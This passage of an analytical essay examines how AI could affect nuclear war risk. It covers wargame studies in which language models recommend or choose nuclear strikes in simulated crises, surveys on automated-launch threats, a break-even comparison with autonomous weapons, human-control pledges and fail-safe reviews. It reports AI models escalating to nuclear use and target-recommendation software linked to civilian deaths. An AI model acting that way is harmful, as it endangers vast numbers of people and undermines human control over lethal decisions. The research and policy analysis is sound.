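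Prompt wording also affected the models that Lamparth and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended more aggressive actions when they first wrote out a discussion than when they stated the team's decision immediately. To learn how a model would advise, researchers would need to give it the same crisis several times, asking it in turn to play the leader, list options for a leader, and predict what a leader would do.

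The forecasts in Payne's study are probably more relevant to advice than the moves. Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the steps run from −95 to 1,000 but are close together at the bottom. A model that predicted a diplomatic protest when the enemy sent troops across the border would count as correct. The worst mistakes came near deadlines. In one game Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into full-scale war. An adviser who made that mistake could leave a president unprepared without recommending a strike. But Payne's models were predicting each other, and they might do better or worse with human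 leaders.

### From advice to a decision

Even if a model recommended a nuclear strike, the leader might ignore it. The danger from such recommendations depends on how often the model makes them and how much they influence the leader:

added chance of a strike = *a* × (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>),

where *a* is the share of crises in which the model recommends a strike, *s*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the leader then orders one, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that the leader would have ordered one in the same crises without the recommendation. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 20 per cent of crises, and its recommendation raises the chance that the leader orders one from 1 to 3 per cent. Using the model would then add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear strike in a crisis. If the leader paid no attention to the model, it would add nothing. A model that talked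 a leader out of a strike would reduce the risk.

The simulated crises were artificial, so they offer only rough evidence about *a*. They offer none about *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>, because no person in them received a model's advice and then decided what to do. They therefore can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Experiments on automation bias show that people often accept wrong advice from a machine, but a president would also hear from generals and diplomats, and would know that millions of lives were at stake.

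A better experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis and randomly assign them advice from a model, advice from a person, or no advice. Some of the advice should be wrong, so researchers could see who noticed. Such a study would still lack the fear and exhaustion of a real crisis, which could make people more careful or more dependent on the model.

### From a commercial model to a military system

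Armed forces might not use the models that these researchers tested, or might train them further first. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4-Base often did, which suggests that such training could have a large effect. It could make a model more restrained, but it could also weaken the restraint the model already has. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse tasks during an operation, and a buyer with that concern may prefer a model that refuses less. Lamparth and colleagues add that training changes how likely a model is to choose an action but can't guarantee what it will do.

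A military system would also have classified information, its own instructions and perhaps a list of approved options. Any of these could change its advice, so testing the commercial version can't show whether the military version is dangerous or safe. But the two may be similar. The Pentagon has used Claude inside its Maven targeting system, so tendencies in commercial models can plausibly carry over into military planning.

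The experiments show that some language models will choose nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis, and their choices can depend heavily on their training and how the researchers set up the crisis. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it almost too cautious. Anyone considering such a system for nuclear advice would have to test the finished version with its real instructions and under time pressure, then test it again after each update.

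### Threats backed by automated launch

Automation could also affect a nuclear crisis by making threats more frightening. Players in RAND's 2020 wargame increased their weapons' autonomy to show resolve. A leader could similarly show resolve by handing the launch decision to a computer and giving up the chance to back down, and the enemy might then give way. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on people in Britain.

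The researchers' scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin himself would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile or aircraft. The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in 2023 and about 1,060 in 2024, each of whom read one version. They then surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both.

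In the first survey, people put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the non-automated one. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a significant effect on their willingness to defy it.

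The members of Parliament put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in both versions. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The surveys provide less evidence about whether automated launch is dangerous. In the first one, automation raised people's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points, but it did not significantly change the estimates of the members of Parliament. Neither group had any experience of such a system. But the scenario is obviously dangerous, since a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983 could be enough to make the computer launch.

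The study's main weakness is that the researchers told all participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, NATO might have no way to check and might suspect a bluff.

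## Whether nuclear command and control is the larger risk

Nobody has measured how much AI changes the chance of a nuclear war, but several researchers and donors already consider this danger greater than the danger from battlefield robots. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), for example, describes the use of AI in nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Their case can be put like this:

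1. A nuclear war would kill far more people than autonomous weapons are likely to.
2. AI can make a nuclear war more likely through surveillance, early warning and advice, without any autonomous weapon.
3. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect those uses of AI.
4. Only a few governments would have to agree on limits for nuclear AI.
5. Therefore AI in nuclear command and control is the larger risk, and people worried about military AI should work on it first.

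The second premise comes from *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, by RAND researchers Geist and Lohn (2018). Their companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), says that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a nuclear weapon. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, Geist said more bluntly that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability".

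The other premises come more from philanthropic research, especially *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), which Christian Ruhl wrote for Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity. He argued that the largest campaign groups concentrate on humanitarian harm and neglect the risk of war between great powers. Such a war could kill millions or billions of people, according to Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. He also thought that donors should focus on the few states most likely to build the systems, and that a treaty banning "killer robots" was not the most tractable solution. But Ruhl counts autonomous weapons among the possible causes of a nuclear war, so he would probably not fully accept the contrast between robots and nuclear command.

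### A break-even sum

Nuclear weapons could kill a billion people without AI, so the potential death toll does not settle which risk is larger. The comparison depends on how much AI changes the chance of a nuclear war.

Suppose autonomous weapons cause 10,000 deaths a year that would not otherwise have happened, and a nuclear war would kill one billion people. Both numbers are invented. If AI in nuclear command and control raises the yearly chance of war by *b*, it causes *b* × 1 billion deaths a year on average. The two risks are then equal when

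*b* = 10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

This is a very small change. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.2 per cent a year without AI, it would only have to rise to 0.201 per cent. The table shows the break-even point under other assumptions.

| Extra deaths a year from autonomous weapons | Break-even if a nuclear war kills 10 million | Break-even if a nuclear war kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
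| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Nobody has measured *b*, and probably nobody can. An increase of one in 100,000 a year means one extra war every 100,000 years on average, and nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years.

The figure could also be negative. If better software caught false alarms and lowered the yearly chance of war by one in 100,000, it would save an average of 10,000 lives a year, and a campaign that kept it out would lead to as many deaths. Someone who thinks AI may well make the world safer could still expect it to raise the risk on average. If they see a 60 per cent chance that AI raises the risk by three in 100,000 and a 40 per cent chance that it lowers it by two in 100,000, the average is an increase of one in 100,000, which is exactly the break-even point.

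The first premise is true, but it makes the comparison depend heavily on guesswork. When a billion lives are at stake, a probability too small for anyone to check can outweigh a large number of documented deaths. The same calculation would make almost anything that might affect nuclear war, such as a new missile or a reckless defence minister, look more important than autonomous weapons. The high stakes are a good reason to investigate nuclear AI, but they don't justify confidence that it is the larger risk.

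Average deaths are also not the only way to compare the two. Some people would rather prevent 10,000 certain deaths than remove a one in 100,000 chance of a billion deaths. Others would give nuclear war extra weight because, in the worst case, it could end humanity and prevent all future generations from existing.

### Whether AI raises the chance of war

The evidence for the second premise is mostly expert opinion. Geist and Lohn held three workshops in 2017, attended by 16, 19 and 15 people, with participants drawn from nuclear security, AI research and government. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but they disagreed about how and why.

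In one session, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find and target an enemy's hidden missiles. A second group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought states could prevent this by learning to fool the software. Geist and Lohn reply that the system only has to look capable to frighten a rival. They add that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works, presumably because the rival would still have missiles left to fire.

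This supports the claim that AI *can* make nuclear war more likely. But the workshops also considered an AI adviser that could make war less likely by reducing human error, as long as no enemy hacked it or fed it false data. The participants were judging systems they imagined for 2040, and nobody could test either prediction.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. If a government is sure it can retaliate, it gains little from launching faster or more automatically, and doing so adds the risk of a software error. But a government that expects to lose its weapons may accept unreliable software if it otherwise could not retaliate at all. Horowitz acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the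 question.

An older decision fits his thesis. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles, but according to Geist and Lohn, it seems to have returned to large missiles in silos because it feared the United States could find the mobile ones. The silo missiles would probably not survive an attack, so Russia would be under pressure to launch them early. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system complicates the thesis because it was meant to guard against the death of the country's leaders rather than the loss of its missiles. A country with plenty of well-hidden weapons might therefore still automate if it feared losing its leaders.

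Even if Horowitz is right, his thesis is only partly reassuring. The figure *b* covers all nine nuclear-armed states, and one frightened state could push it past the break-even point. Confident states can also frighten others. Geist and Lohn point out that the United States wants to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, while Russia and China fear that the same technology could eventually threaten theirs. So even if the United States keeps AI out of its launch procedures, its tracking could make another country more willing to automate.

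The type of government may matter too. Horowitz suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers, might use AI to reduce the number of people who could disobey an order to launch. Stanislav Petrov's doubts in 1983 may look like good judgment to most people, but a dictator might consider him an unreliable junior officer. Such a ruler might automate even with a secure second-strike capability, but would also be reluctant to hand power to a machine.

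Horowitz expects the danger to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. The worst period would be when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to use the software before engineers have made it reliable. AI might therefore raise the chance of war for some years and lower it afterwards. If so, the most useful response may be to slow adoption during the early period. A permanent ban would do that too, but it would also prevent the later benefits.

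### What a ban would miss

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software that provides nuclear warnings or advice, because software that informs a person is not a weapon under any of the usual definitions. The ban might not even cover a computer that launched nuclear missiles by itself, because people would have chosen the targets years earlier and the computer would decide only when to attack.

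But the third premise leaves out another route to nuclear war. Autonomous boats that start shooting at each other in a strait could cause a crisis between nuclear powers, and a ban would prevent that. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warns of a further danger, that autonomous weapons loitering near a country's nuclear forces could make that country doubt its ability to retaliate.

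The break-even calculation includes only the people whom autonomous weapons kill directly, so it omits these effects. If the weapons also raised the yearly chance of nuclear war by one in 100,000, their average toll would double from 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year. AI in nuclear command would then have to raise that chance by two in 100,000 to be equally dangerous.

Christopher Ford, who formerly oversaw arms control at the US State Department, rejects the idea that nuclear command is the main danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) suggests that the risk may be much greater where conventional war meets nuclear deterrence. He compares a war between nuclear powers to two games that leaders have to play at once. They try to win the conventional fight while trying not to frighten the enemy into using nuclear weapons, and the same target can matter in both games.

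Suppose targeting software ranks a bunker first because most of the enemy army's orders pass through it, but the bunker also relays orders to nuclear missile crews. The enemy might mistake the bunker's destruction for the start of a nuclear war, as it might with an attack on a shared satellite. The software was built to rank targets by military value, and an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds is unlikely to ask what else the bunker does. Planners could put such bunkers on a no-strike list only if they knew about them, and the enemy may keep its nuclear communications secret.

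Ford offers this as his own judgment and gives no case in which it has happened. But if he is right, the comparison between robots and nuclear command leaves out what may be the worst danger. The software in the bunker example advises officers in a conventional war, so neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would cover it.

Ford also thinks AI advice could improve a president's decision after a warning of nuclear attack. A president with a few minutes to decide has a few prepared options and little chance to change them. Software could quickly adapt a plan, for instance to spare a city, and estimate how many civilians would die. Kimball wants governments to rule out this use of AI. Ford is right to compare it with a hurried president's decision, rather than that of one who has days to consult experts. But better options don't help if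 the warning is false, and a president may find it easier to order an attack that looks limited.

Ford's most extreme suggestion is that once a full-scale nuclear war has begun, there is some logic in letting fully autonomous AI destroy the enemy's remaining weapons. Each side would be trying to do this as fast as possible to limit the damage it suffered, much as a ship's crew sets its gun to automatic when missiles are coming. But a leader would still have to decide that such a war had begun, and if that decision rested on a false alarm, the AI would start a nuclear war.

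### Present and possible deaths

AI in conventional war has already been linked to deaths, while nobody is known to have died because of AI in nuclear command. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, writes that the consequences of automation are "not theoretical", because target-identification software has misclassified civilians. Children at the school in Minab died after Maven recommended the site as a target.

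This is a serious objection to putting nuclear risk first. People who are dying now have a claim to help that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of *b*. But the best evidence of present harm, from Gaza and Iran, concerns target-recommendation software rather than autonomous weapons. That evidence is a stronger reason to improve the checks on target lists than to rank autonomous weapons above nuclear command.

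The evidence of deaths from autonomous weapons themselves is thinner. *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 research update from Founders Pledge, calls "slaughterbots" a regular feature of the war in Ukraine and estimates that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, though most of those drones have pilots. The update also cites a Metaculus forecast of a 75 per cent chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That threshold is far below the 10,000 deaths a year in the break-even calculation. If autonomous weapons caused 100 extra deaths a year, AI in nuclear command would only have to add one in 10 million to the yearly chance of nuclear war to be equally dangerous.

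Some people reject the choice, since governments and researchers can work on both risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting on nuclear AI that the federation held with the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Kimball asks for binding rules on both in the same speech. Research on automation bias or crisis hotlines is also useful in both fields.

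Ruhl's advice to donors depended on how few people were working on strategic risks in 2022. The subject has since drawn more attention, including a meeting of Nobel laureates near Rome in July 2026, though this may not have brought much money. A donation can also do more good when it goes toward the smaller risk. If nuclear AI were ten times as dangerous as autonomous weapons, but a donation could remove only a hundredth as large a share of its danger, the donation would do ten times as much good by reducing the risk from autonomous weapons.

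### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, while the CCW has 128 parties, any one of which can block a treaty. This difference is the main support for the fourth premise, and governments have indeed made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons. The table is based mostly on Kimball's collection of the wording of these promises. "Warning and advice" means the information and recommendations that reach a leader before a decision.

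| Promise | Human control of launch | Human control of warning and advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Yes | Yes, in actions critical to "informing" a decision | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Political pledge |
| US law, 2024 | Yes, in carrying out a president's decision | Not in the part that Kimball quotes | Law, which Congress can change |
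| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Yes | Partly, through "control and oversight" of the systems | Recommendation |
| Russia, May 2026 | People play "a decisive role" | Unclear | National statement |
| United States, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in "informing" a decision | National statement |

Every promise in the table concerns launch, the decision leaders are least likely to give to a machine anyway. Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" for this reason. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the statement was a valuable first step but much work remained. A first step can matter, especially if it makes building an automatic launch system embarrassing for a later leader.

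Warning and advice get much less attention, although the second premise depends on them. China's agreement with Biden does not mention them. The 2022 pledge does, but its wording would allow an officer to pass an AI-generated assessment to the president without examining it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly says it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on such assessments. The second and fourth premises support each other less than they seem to, because the use of AI that governments have found easiest to rule out is probably not the one most likely to cause a war.

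India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea made none of the national or joint promises in the table. Horowitz suggests that states less secure in their ability to retaliate would be less willing to sign an agreement on human control, so the states most tempted to automate may be the hardest to persuade to join. The World Economic Forum's article concludes that keeping the nuclear peace would require every nuclear power to cooperate. An agreement between the United States and China alone would still be worth having, but it would cover only part of the risk.

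It is also unfair to compare a nuclear promise, which presidents can make in an afternoon, with a treaty on autonomous weapons, which has to define what it forbids. Non-binding support for limits on autonomous weapons is also easy to find, as October's vote in the General Assembly committee showed, and nobody has yet negotiated a binding agreement on nuclear AI. Kimball notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and that a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. If nuclear treaties are this difficult, one on nuclear AI would probably not be much easier to negotiate than a ban on autonomous weapons.

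Founders Pledge has some evidence for its strategy. It helped to fund unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts before the Biden–Xi statement, and sees the statement as a product of years of such work. The talks cost little and may have helped. But nobody can tell whether the two presidents would have made this fairly easy promise anyway, and Founders Pledge is judging its own grants.

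### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding about military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

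The broad version would forbid a ship's gun from shooting down a missile on its own, which neither navy is likely to accept. The narrow version would allow a president to approve a war and then let thousands of autonomous drones choose their own targets. It would probably not change current practice, since people already decide whether to start major operations. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation, but Xi had already agreed with Biden that people should make that decision.

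The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to military AI or AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding works or how anyone would monitor compliance.

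In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were refusing to support binding rules on autonomous weapons. Two leaders can agree on a principle much more easily than 128 governments can agree on rules, but the refusal also suggests that the Trump administration did not think the principle required binding rules.

The earlier summit in September may prove more useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two sides would set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They also scheduled an AI dialogue for November. If autonomous boats or drones started shooting at each other, the channel could help leaders find out what had happened before they sent more forces, as long as someone on the other side answered.

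### What other governments could verify

A government cannot tell from satellite images whether a person or a program assessed the latest warning at a rival's command centre. Even an inspector on site might see an officer at every desk without learning whether the officers ever disagreed with the software. Nuclear-armed states would be very unlikely to admit inspectors, because knowledge of how their command systems work could help an enemy disable those systems.

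Most participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable. Many thought it would be impossible or would require unacceptable measures, such as interning AI researchers. Some suggested controlling the few factories that make advanced chips, but many others were sceptical. A more practical suggestion was to monitor the equipment AI depends on, such as the vehicles and aircraft that carry its sensors. For example, two states might agree to keep underwater drones out of each other's submarine patrol areas. Each could look for violations without examining any software, though small, quiet drones would be difficult to find.

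Other proposals would give governments more information but would not verify compliance. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds independent audits and automatic "firebreaks", safeguards that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Kimball's clearest example is to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from the launch system. Engineers can confirm that two systems are disconnected much more easily than they can check how a program behaves, at least within their own country. The separation would stop the software from launching missiles, but its output could still lead a president to order a launch.

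Some safety measures need no verification because a country benefits from them whatever its rivals do. If the United States keeps its satellite and radar assessments separate, it is less likely to respond to a false alarm, even if Russia combines its own. That makes Russia safer too. Horowitz suggests that governments could share technology or advice that makes nuclear systems safer without making them more powerful. His precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. He admits that it is unclear what an AI equivalent would look like.

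### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI, another measure a country can take alone. A fail-safe review is a thorough, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible.

Earlier reviewers could often assume that systems behaved largely as their designers intended, that engineers could test them adequately, and that people made the important judgments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold with AI. A computer chip that passed a test last year will probably behave the same way today, but a language model may behave differently after an update or when an analyst rewords a question.

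A good review would also cover software outside the nuclear system. As an exercise, reviewers could insert a false report into a conventional intelligence program, for instance that snowploughs at a missile base are fuel trucks. They would then track how far the report got, who questioned it, and whether the president's briefing still mentioned the software's stated uncertainty. This would test the kind of error that pledges about launch do not address. It would cost very little compared with a new warning satellite, and no other government would have to agree.

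Reviews cannot establish how often a warning system will raise false alarms in a real crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also observes that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of specialist, and the AI specialists would need security clearances and access to the software. If a company updated its model every few months, a review every five years would mostly examine systems no longer in use. Governments would have to repeat the relevant tests after each major update.

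The reviewers' independence is the hardest condition to meet. A defence ministry that chooses the reviewers and keeps their findings secret can ignore an inconvenient result, and an autocrat may not find anyone willing to report one. Rivals would also learn little from a secret review. A government could publish the questions its reviewers asked and confirm that it had fixed the faults they found, without describing the faults. Rivals could then use the same questions to review their own systems, though this would not prove that the first government's systems were safe.
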